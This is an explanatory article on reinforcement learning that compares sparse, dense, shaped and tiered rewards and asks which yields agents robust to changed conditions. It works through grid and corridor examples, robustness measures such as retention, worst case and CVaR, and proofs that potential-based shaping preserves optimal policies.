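# Whether reward shaping produces more robust reinforcement learning agents than sparse rewards

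## What are sparse, dense, shaped and tiered rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a computer network, is called the environment. At each step the agent observes its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. People write the rule that produces this number. They can reward the agent only when it completes its task, or along the way as well, and researchers disagree about which approach makes an agent better able to cope when conditions differ from those of its training.

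An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and the goal of learning as the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a gamma of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives seven steps from now adds $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, to the return. An agent with a gamma near 0 optimizes for little beyond the next reward, and raising gamma toward 1 gives later rewards more weight.

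Training usually runs in episodes. An episode starts from an initial state and ends with success, failure or a limit on the number of steps, after which the environment resets. Early on the agent acts more or less at random, and training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that preceded high returns. The network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the environment itself involve chance. The seed is the number that fixes all this randomness for one training run. Two seeds can produce quite different policies from the same reward, so a single run is weak evidence about that reward. For this reason, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained the agents in each of their network-defence experiments in 25 independent runs.

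### One task, four rewards

An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the top-right corner, moving one square at a time. A wall fills the middle column except for its central square, so every route passes through that gap. The shortest route takes eight steps. An agent that first walks to the top row on the near side of the wall has to come back down to the gap and needs twelve steps.

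A sparse reward for this task gives 1 for entering the goal square and 0 for everything else. All failed attempts receive the same total reward, and the agent has nothing to guide its search until it first succeeds, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Even after a success, the agent has to work out which of its steps contributed.

A dense reward gives the agent information at most steps. For example, the designer could keep the reward of 1 at the goal, add 0.1 for each step that brings the agent a square closer, and subtract 0.1 for each step away. Distance is the number of rows plus columns left to cross, ignoring the wall.

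Potential-based shaping looks similar but follows a fixed formula. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi$, and adds to the task's own reward the quantity

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, suggest the negative distance to the target as a potential for a robot arm. In the grid, let the potential be minus 0.1 times the distance. The opening step from distance 8 to distance 7 then earns 0.9 × (−0.7) + 0.8 = 0.17, and the step back costs 0.02. The discount factor in the formula seems a fussy detail, but it is what makes this kind of shaping provably safe for the best policy.

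A tiered reward groups states or milestones into ranked levels and assigns larger rewards to higher levels. A formal construction of the same name also specifies how far apart the levels must be. In the grid, passing the gap is an obvious milestone, so the designer could give the agent 0.2 the first time it does so and 1 when it reaches the goal.

With gamma at 0.9, three behaviours earn these returns:

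| Reward | Eight-step route | Twelve-step route | Walks into the dead end and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (sparse) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Distance gained (dense) | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Potential difference (shaped) | 1.28 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Milestones (tiered) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0 |

All four rewards rank the eight-step route first, so an agent that learned perfectly would behave the same way under each of them. The differences matter for an agent that has not yet found the goal. Under the distance reward, the dead end is worth 0.41 and never leaving the start is worth nothing, so an agent that has not discovered the gap has a reason to stay at the wall. Under the potential-based reward, the dead end is worth 0.80, but so is standing still at the start over a long episode, or any other failure. Each value in the potential-based row is the sparse value plus 0.80.

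Published tasks combine these elements. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) uses small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, pick up an axe and then catch a deer. The sparse reward gives 100 for each completed task. One shaped version adds 1 for picking up an intermediate item and subtracts 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal. Another also adds 1 for the item but omits the distance term and subtracts 100 if the agent drops the item, presumably because the agent could otherwise collect the same point repeatedly.

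### Density and shaping are different things

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) observe in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that few papers blaming sparse rewards for their difficulties define the term. They define a reward's density as the share of possible moves that yield more than the base reward, which is the reward for most moves and is typically zero. A reward is sparse if its density is above zero but far below one. The grid has 20 squares besides the goal and four moves from each, counting bumps into walls, which makes 80 moves. Two of them enter the goal, so the success-only reward has a density of 0.025. Under the distance reward, 28 moves yield more than the base, so the density is 0.35. The definition sets no threshold, so it can rank tasks by density but cannot divide them into sparse and dense. Density also does not measure difficulty. When Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked some unrewarded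 moves in a small maze, the density rose, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

The idea of a base reward explains why a reward can be called sparse even if it is never zero. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that rotates a crystal to a target orientation, and calls its reward sparse. The agent receives −1 at every step and +100 at the target. The step penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't indicate which way to turn the crystal.

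In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call a reward spatially sparse when few actions yield a high reward, and temporally sparse when reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other, but the grid's success-only reward has both.

Whether a reward is shaped does not depend on how often the agent receives it. Shaping means adding terms to a reward that already expresses the task. A dense reward may involve no shaping, because the task itself may consist of something the agent can do at many steps. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in the video game Minecraft where the goal is to collect wood, and the agent receives 1 for each unit until it has 64. Similarly, one of the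 rewards in Bates and colleagues' experiments deducts 1 at every time step for each computer that an attacker holds, and the whole purpose of the defence is to keep that number low. A more elaborate reward in the same study also penalises the agent's defensive actions, which is a step towards shaping. Shaping rewards can also be infrequent, like the bonus for passing the gap in the grid, which the agent receives once per episode.

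The label "sparse" is especially unreliable when a task has milestones. The main task of the Minecraft competition is to obtain a diamond, which requires a chain of tools and materials. Guss and colleagues present it as a sparse-reward problem, yet their agents receive a reward the first time they reach each of twelve milestones, from 1 point for the first log to 1,024 for the diamond. The steps before the diamond add up to 547 points. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says the reward doubles from each subtask to the next, with a fourfold jump for the diamond. In Guss and colleagues' list, however, two pairs of milestones have the same reward (the stick and the crafting table at 4, the furnace and the stone pickaxe at 32), so the reward doubles from level to level and not from item to item. This makes it a tiered reward.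 *SEIHAI* (2021), on a system built for the competition, nevertheless lists the same rewards under the heading "Sparse Reward", and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, also write of finding the twelve items "from sparse rewards". Success on this task is therefore poor evidence about agents that receive no reward until the end.

Different rewards also make agents' scores hard to compare. The Minecraft competition includes two versions of a task in which the agent navigates to a goal 64 metres away. The sparse version gives a reward of 100 on arrival, and the dense version adds a reward at every tick for the change in distance to the goal. Human players scored 100 in the sparse version and 164 in the dense one for doing the same thing. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored 0.00 with the sparse reward and 55.59 with the dense one.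 An average of 55.59 could mean that the agent arrived in about a third of its episodes, or that it covered most of the distance every time and never arrived. Comparing agents that learned from different rewards requires a task score, a measure of success that does not depend on the reward. Bates and colleagues used the number of compromised computers, including those that an attacker took and lost again within a single time step, which the ordinary rewards did not count.

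### Why anyone has to choose

Rewarding an agent only for success often does not work, because agents learn better from some rewards than from others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a fighting game in which standard algorithms could not learn to play well from wins and losses alone, so the researchers added rewards for damage dealt and penalties for damage taken.

Sparse rewards can be especially hard to earn in robotics. In one benchmark in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), a robotic hand has to turn an egg-shaped object to a target orientation. The sparse version gives a reward only when the angle is within 0.1 radians and the position within 0.01 units, which random finger movements will seldom achieve. Guss and colleagues note that in driving, the number of trials reinforcement learning needs is itself an obstacle. A reward that shortens training is therefore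 appealing. With language models, the choice can simply be how to grade an answer. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), a model that puts the pieces of a document back in order can earn either partial credit or nothing unless the whole order is right.

Whether the easier training also yields a hardier agent is another question, and there are two opposed expectations about it.

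One argument for guiding an agent with extra rewards is that it lets the agent see and master more of its task. An agent that rarely gets through the gap in the wall has little experience of the far side, so it is unlikely to do well there under new conditions. A guided agent gets there early and can spend the rest of its training on the remaining difficulties. *SA-VLA* (2026), a study of robots that act on images and instructions, takes this view, calling reward density a key factor for robust adaptation. Its dense rewards produced faster and smoother learning, including in tests on spatial changes the robots had not been specifically trained for. The paper's explanation is that step-by-step rewards direct random exploration towards useful states and keep the policy from picking up accidental habits. However, much of its evidence concerns the speed and stability of learning, and an agent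 can learn quickly and smoothly without being any better prepared for change.

The opposing view is that shaping ties the agent to the designer's route and proxies. A designer who rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal assumes that this is how to reach it, and the dead end in the grid shows that this assumption can be wrong. Co-Reyes and colleagues add that shaping often requires knowledge an agent in the real world would not have, such as the positions of objects or the order of the steps, and that the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best for the task. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards set arbitrary trade-offs, such as between having a compromised machine and having to restore it, whereas a sparse reward leaves more solutions open. They grant that sparse rewards generally need more training, and they argue for them only where the reward matches the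 goal and the agent encounters it often.

The two expectations may each hold for part of the same training run. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long manipulation tasks, found that dense rewards helped most while the policy was weak. As the policy improved, the extra rewards may have diluted the signal from success and drawn it towards local gains. In one of the paper's settings, rewards for finished subtasks worked better than rewards for continuous progress, and the method now phases out shaping during training.

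## What does it mean for a trained agent to be robust?

Whether a reward produces more robust agents depends on what they must withstand. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in one's environment, and says researchers pursue it for specific uncertainties, such as changes in a system's physical parameters. Researchers test an agent by freezing its policy, changing the environment and measuring how far the task score falls.

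Freezing the policy separates robustness from the ability to learn quickly after a change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this setting zero-shot generalisation, meaning that the agent gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them. A policy with a memory can still adjust within an episode, for example after slipping on the floor in its first few steps. Kirk and colleagues consider the restriction realistic because current algorithms often need too many trials, or make too many dangerous mistakes, to learn while deployed. An organisation that audits a policy for safety would also have to repeat the audit after every update.

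### What can change after training

Layouts and starting points are the easiest things to vary when testing an agent. Many researchers use Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a seed determines the level. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained agents on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and tested them on 100 others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues listed as suitable for generalisation tests, 42 vary the starting state or layout, and only 19 vary the dynamics (the effects of the agent's actions). Their explanation is that rearranging objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A report that an agent "generalises" may therefore cover only new layouts, which is weak evidence that the agent can handle changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor.

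How far the test conditions are from the training conditions also matters. Suppose a robot trains on floors with friction between 0.4 and 0.8, carrying loads of 1 to 3 kilograms. A test at a friction of 0.6 is interpolation, and a test at 0.2 is extrapolation. If the heavy loads in training always came with rough floors, a test with a heavy load on a smooth floor is between the two. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, where each value appeared in training but the combination did not.

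Other changes affect what the agent perceives or how its body responds. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which experimenters can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack or a lasting shift, such as lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 units. In one experiment, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot. The performance of standard learning algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only at test. Noise is familiar to an agent that trained with it, so a robustness score means little unless the experimenters also state what the agent met in training.

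Moving a policy from simulation to a real machine combines several of these changes. Kirk and colleagues treat it as a case of zero-shot generalisation in which the dynamics, the observations and the range of states all change, while the reward probably does not. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a significant loss of performance in such transfers. If the policy fails on the real robot, researchers cannot tell from the failure alone which difference caused it. An agent that handles simulated noise well may still fail for some other reason.

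Opponents are a separate problem, which Kirk and colleagues left out of their survey. An unfamiliar opponent may just play differently, whereas an adversary looks for the agent's weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes contests between simulated robots whose policies were trained by self-play, which should have prepared them for hostile opponents. The researchers then trained attackers against these fixed policies. The attackers won by confusing their victims rather than by becoming strong players, and the victims did better when they could not see the attacker's position. Retraining a victim against its attacker didn't solve the problem, because the researchers could train a new attacker to beat it.

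An agent can withstand one kind of change and fail badly under another. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary policies with policies trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their input. Across a wide range of settings, the specially trained policies were less robust to more natural changes. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, compared four algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart. An algorithm that trains the agent against a disruptive adversary did best with random noise on the actions, while PPO, a standard algorithm with no special provision for robustness, did best with random noise on the observations. The timing of a disturbance also mattered. False observations lasting two steps did no harm even at very large magnitudes, but all four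 algorithms struggled to keep the pole up when the observations were disturbed in a repeating sawtooth pattern.

### Two routes past a pit

Training results can't establish whether an agent is robust. In a constructed example, an agent has to cross a room to reach a goal by one of two eight-step routes. One runs beside a pit for three steps, and the other stays clear of it. The floor is dry during training, so every step goes where the agent directs it. Agents taking either route succeed in 100% of their episodes and earn the same return under the success-only reward.

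At test the floor is wet. Each step beside the pit now carries a 0.1 probability of falling in, which ends the episode. The agent on the pit-side route reaches the goal only if it stays up three times in a row:

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

Its success rate is therefore about 73%, while the agent on the safe route still succeeds every time. Ten thousand more training episodes would not have revealed this difference, because both agents succeed equally often on a dry floor. Whatever led each agent to its route in training, whether a bonus the designer placed along one of them or luck in early exploration, also determined how well it copes with the wet floor.

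This does not make the safe-route agent robust in general. Suppose the floor stays dry during testing but someone puts a barrier across the safe route. If each agent has learned only its own route, the safe-route agent gets stuck and the pit-side agent succeeds every time.

Researchers have long used similar grids. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one in which an agent walks near a cliff, and certain squares force it downwards whatever action it chooses. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move, −49 for falling off the cliff and 101 for reaching the target. It can learn to avoid the traps because it meets them during training, unlike the agent in the two-route room, whose training contains no falls.

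### Average score, drop and retention

The simplest measure of robustness is the average task score under the changed conditions. If $J(\pi, e)$ is the mean task score of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, and there are $N$ test environments, it is

$$J_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi, e_i)$$

With $J_{\text{train}}$ for the score under training conditions, two comparisons follow:

$$\text{drop} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}} \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{J_{\text{test}}}{J_{\text{train}}}$$

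The pit-side agent has a drop of 27 percentage points and a retention of 0.73. Kirk and colleagues call the drop the generalisation gap and measure it in return. They note that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap near zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Retention has the same flaw. A half-trained agent that takes the safe route but runs out of time in 40% of episodes, on both wet and dry floors, has a perfect retention of 1, yet it reaches the goal less often on wet floors than the pit-side agent does.

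The drop in performance from training to testing may still be worth considering. Benchmarks usually differ a great deal from the settings in which people want to use an agent, and Kirk and colleagues grant that someone might prefer an algorithm with a lower test score and a smaller drop, because its performance in a new setting should be easier to predict. They still recommend putting performance in specific test settings first and using the drop as a supplement. That seems right for comparing rewards, too. A reward that leaves its agents half-trained should not be judged better just because their scores were too low to drop much.

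Retention also requires a positive score with a meaningful zero. If an agent scores −20 in training and −40 at test, its retention is 2, although its performance has worsened. Returns that include a penalty for every step are often negative, which is another reason to use a task score instead. Even with a task score, the averaging method matters. Glossop divided the penalties in each run by the number of steps it lasted, and one algorithm seemed to do better than the others under large disturbances because its pole fell early, ending the run.

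### Worst cases and unlucky episodes

An average can hide an environment in which the agent nearly always fails. The standard way to express concern about such environments is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The robust version replaces the single list of transition probabilities $P$ with a set of possible ones, $\mathcal{P}$, called the uncertainty set. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of a fixed policy as its expected return under the least favourable member of the set:

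$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The task score can replace the return here. If the risk of falling at each pit-side step can range from 0 to 0.2, the pit-side agent's worst-case success rate is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

The worst-case result depends on the set of environments and on whether the imagined adversary chooses from it before or after the agent acts. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions, each of which leads to a reward of either 50 or 100. A single unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.9, is both the chance that the first action yields 50 and the chance that the second yields 100. If the adversary sets this probability after seeing the agent's action, it can hold the expected reward down to 55. If it has to choose beforehand,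 its best choice is 0.5, which gives the agent an expected reward of 75 from either action.

Experimenters can only try a finite number of environments, so the worst one they find may not be the worst there is. Worst-case performance also ignores how likely each environment is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason why designs based on the worst case tend to be too conservative. For example, a policy might take a long detour around a danger that rarely arises.

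Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at unlucky episodes instead of unlucky environments. It is the mean score in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_{\alpha}\right]$$

where $X$ is the score of an episode and $q_\alpha$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. Bates and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.05 in their network-defence experiments and evaluated final policies for 1,000 episodes, which for a single policy means looking at its worst 50. At $\alpha = 1$ the measure is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the single worst outcome. Suppose one agent scores 80 in every episode and another scores 100 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the remainder. The second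 has the better mean, 95 against 80, but its CVaR at 5% is 0 and the first agent's is 80.

The formula needs care when episodes simply succeed or fail. Consider an agent that fails in 3% of its episodes. The worst 5% consist of three failures for every two successes, so the CVaR should be 0.4. But the score at the 5% mark is already a success, and since no score is higher than that, the formula averages over all episodes and gives 0.97. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use a definition that avoids this. They state it for costs, and for scores it becomes

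$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \max_{w}\left\{ w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(w - X,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

With $w = 1$ this gives $1 - 0.03/0.05 = 0.4$, as it should.

Chow and colleagues also connected bad luck to wrong models by proving that a policy's CVaR equals its expected result when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities within a budget. The adversary multiplies the probabilities of individual transitions by factors whose product along any trajectory may not exceed $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the budget is 20, so an agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a CVaR of 0.8, the success rate it would have if failure were twenty times as common. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on this connection.

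CVaR measured in training can't reveal that the pit-side agent is fragile. The agent never falls on the dry floor where it trains, so its CVaR there is a perfect 1 at every level of $\alpha$. The theorem covers dangers that are more frequent than in the model, but not dangers that are absent from it, because multiplying a probability of zero by twenty still gives zero. On the wet floor, the agent's CVaR at 5% is 0, because more than a quarter of its episodes end in the pit.

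### How the measures can disagree

The table below applies these measures to the three agents from the room with the pit.

| Measure | Pit-side agent | Safe-route agent | Half-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in training, dry floor | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Success at test, 0.1 risk per pit-side step | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Drop | 27 points | 0 | 0 |
| Retention | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case, risk between 0 and 0.2 | 51% | 100% | 60% |
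| CVaR at 5%, same test | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The safe-route agent comes first or ties for first on every row. The order of the other two depends on the measure. The pit-side agent has the higher test score, but the half-trained agent has the smaller drop, the higher retention and the better worst case. The pit-side agent would have the better worst case if the range of risks ended at 0.15, where it still succeeds 61% of the time. CVaR at 5% is the same for both, since both fail far more than 5% of the time.

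An agent can keep a larger share of its score under noise and still score lower on average. Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared plain PPO with a version that has a memory of earlier steps on a pole-balancing task. Without noise, the plain agents scored nearly 500, about 229 points more than the agents with memory. At the highest of six noise levels, the plain agents had fallen to about 160, and the agents with memory were 132 points ahead. The agents with memory did better on Rodić's summary measure, which is the area under the curve of score against noise, divided by the noise-free score. This amounts to average retention. Yet averaging the reported differences over all six levels puts the plain agents about 91 points ahead. Choosing between the two therefore requires knowing how noisy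 the sensors will be.

Training an agent for the worst case can also lower its average performance. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) presents M2TD3, an algorithm that trains for the worst case, and a "soft" variant intended to recover some average performance. But in *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark that reports both average and worst-case scores, M2TD3 scored higher on both than the ordinary algorithm it builds on.

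### Unreliable training and wrong goals

Papers sometimes call a training method robust because it works every time, but this is different from the robustness of a trained agent. Chan and colleagues distinguish variation during training, either over time within a run or between runs, from variation between the episodes of a finished policy. They measure typical spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the worst outcomes by conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR across runs describes the worst training runs, while CVaR across episodes describes a finished agent's worst episodes, so the term alone does not show which property a paper is reporting. In their experiments, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

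In the room with the pit, a training method could produce the pit-side agent in all 25 runs. Its training would be perfectly reliable, but every agent's success rate would fall by 27 points on the wet floor. Another method might produce the safe-route agent in 20 runs and agents that learn nothing in the other five. It would be less reliable, but every agent from its successful runs could cope with the wet floor. If a method produced each route half the time, its mean success rate on the wet floor would be 86%, although no single agent would have that rate. Results for individual runs would show the two kinds of agent.

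An agent can score low under new conditions and still be competent. Suppose the goal was in the same corner throughout training and the test moves it to the middle of the room. An agent that has learned to go to the corner will walk there in eight steps, avoid every hazard and score nothing. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Shaping can encourage it by rewarding something that accompanies success only during training. An agent that fell into the pit every time would have equally low retention. To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter has to record where the agent ended up as well as whether it succeeded.

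## Does shaping change the best policy or only the route to it?

Adding rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, so an agent may learn the new optimum perfectly and still fail at its task. Potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, avoids this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potential function $\Phi$ is badly chosen. This kind of shaping can therefore make an agent more or less robust only by changing how the agent learns.

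### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains a state's discounted potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ approaches zero. The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and can't change their ranking. In the grid from the first section, the starting square had a potential of −0.8, which is why every return in the potential-based row was 0.80 higher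 than the sparse one.

Shaping also preserves the differences in return between policies, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best under the shaped reward is also 0.05 below the best on the task itself. The cancellation happens within each episode regardless of how much the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) use this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* to extend the guarantee to agents that observe only a small area around themselves.

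Terminal states need a potential of zero because the size of the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. Suppose a designer gives every state, including the goal, a potential of −2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step adds an extra reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. If the goal is four steps away and gives a reward of 1, walking straight to it returns 0.73 from the task and 0.69 from the extra rewards, or 1.42 in total. Wandering forever returns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Setting the goal's potential to zero raises the extra reward for the last step from 0.2 to 2, and the direct route then returns 2.73.

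Time limits are a harder case because an episode may stop in a nonterminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, hold that the potential must be zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set it to zero, and calculated that with a gamma of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the resulting error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

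Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this means no other form is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities, not that all other shaping is harmful. The distance reward in the first section's grid is not potential-based when gamma is 0.9, yet it still ranked the shortest route first.

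This distinction matters once conditions change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) write in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies "under arbitrary transition dynamics". The best policy for a wet floor is therefore the same with or without the shaping, although an agent whose policy is frozen can no longer learn it. A different bonus might be harmless on a dry floor but favour the wrong behaviour on a wet one.

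### A corridor with five cells

Number the cells of a corridor from 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step forward or back, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode. Gamma is 0.9. Let the potentials of cells 0 to 3 be 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and let the goal's be 0. These are the best returns the agent could get from each cell without shaping. With shaping, its moves earn the following rewards:

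| Cell | Potential | Step forward | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 (bumps into the wall) |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 (enters the goal) | −0.190 |

For example, stepping back from cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. Entering the goal earns the task's reward of 1 minus cell 3's potential of 1, for a total of 0.

An agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of 0.729 without shaping and 0 with it. An agent that goes to cell 1, back to cell 0 and then to the goal gets 0.590 without shaping and −0.139 with it. Shaping lowers both returns by 0.729, the potential of cell 0, so the detour reduces the return by 0.139 either way.

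Shaping changes how soon the agent can tell the two apart. Without it, the agent learns nothing from its steps until it first enters cell 4. With shaping, the agent learns that stepping back from cell 1 is a mistake the first time it does so. If its estimates all start at zero, it can identify the best policy after trying each backward move once.

A designer who knows these potentials has already solved the task, which *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes as a circular problem. In practice, potentials are guesses. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for example by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment, even though the optimal policies remain the same.

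### Shaping as a first guess

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. In its simplest form, it stores these estimates in a table. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state.

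Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the task's reward but starts with each entry in its table raised by the potential of that entry's state. Wiewiora proved that the two tables always change by the same amounts if both learners have the same experiences.

To see why in the corridor, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and let the shaped learner's estimates start at 0. When it steps back from cell 1 to cell 0, it receives −0.154, and its estimate for that move falls by 0.077, from 0 to −0.077. The unshaped learner's estimates start at the potentials, 0.81 in cell 1 and 0.729 in cell 0. It receives no reward for the same step, so its target is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, and its estimate also falls by 0.077, from 0.81 to 0.733. The two tables still differ by 0.81 for both moves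 in cell 1, and both learners now prefer to go forward. Since the tables still differ by the potentials, the same argument applies to every later step.

Shaping a table-based learner thus gives it a first guess about the value of each state, with the known effects of good and bad first guesses. Wiewiora notes that when the guesses are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent favors actions it has not yet tried.

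For the two learners to behave alike, their choice of action must also depend only on the differences between estimates. Most common rules meet this condition, including always taking the highest-valued action, with or without occasional random moves. A rule that chose each action with probability proportional to its estimate would break this condition. With estimates of 1 and 2, it would pick the second action 67% of the time, but only 52% of the time if the state's potential added 10 to both.

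The equivalence is much less certain with neural networks. A table entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state, but adjusting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko note that the values for unvisited states may therefore have changed from their initial settings before the agent reaches them. Wiewiora left the question open for continuous states, but suggested that shaping might still help there because a potential can use any information about the state, even if the agent's representation is restricted.

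Some algorithms, like PPO, don't choose actions from such estimates. PPO trains a policy network together with a critic, a second network that estimates the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping would leave PPO's learning signal unchanged if the critic's estimates were already lower by exactly the potential. In practice the critic has to learn this adjustment from what the agent observes, which may be difficult when the potential depends on the agent's position on a map and the agent sees only nearby squares.

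### Shifting and scaling the potential

Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same number to every non-terminal potential can determine whether an agent learns at all within its training budget. In theory, this should not affect the outcome, because it changes all returns equally.

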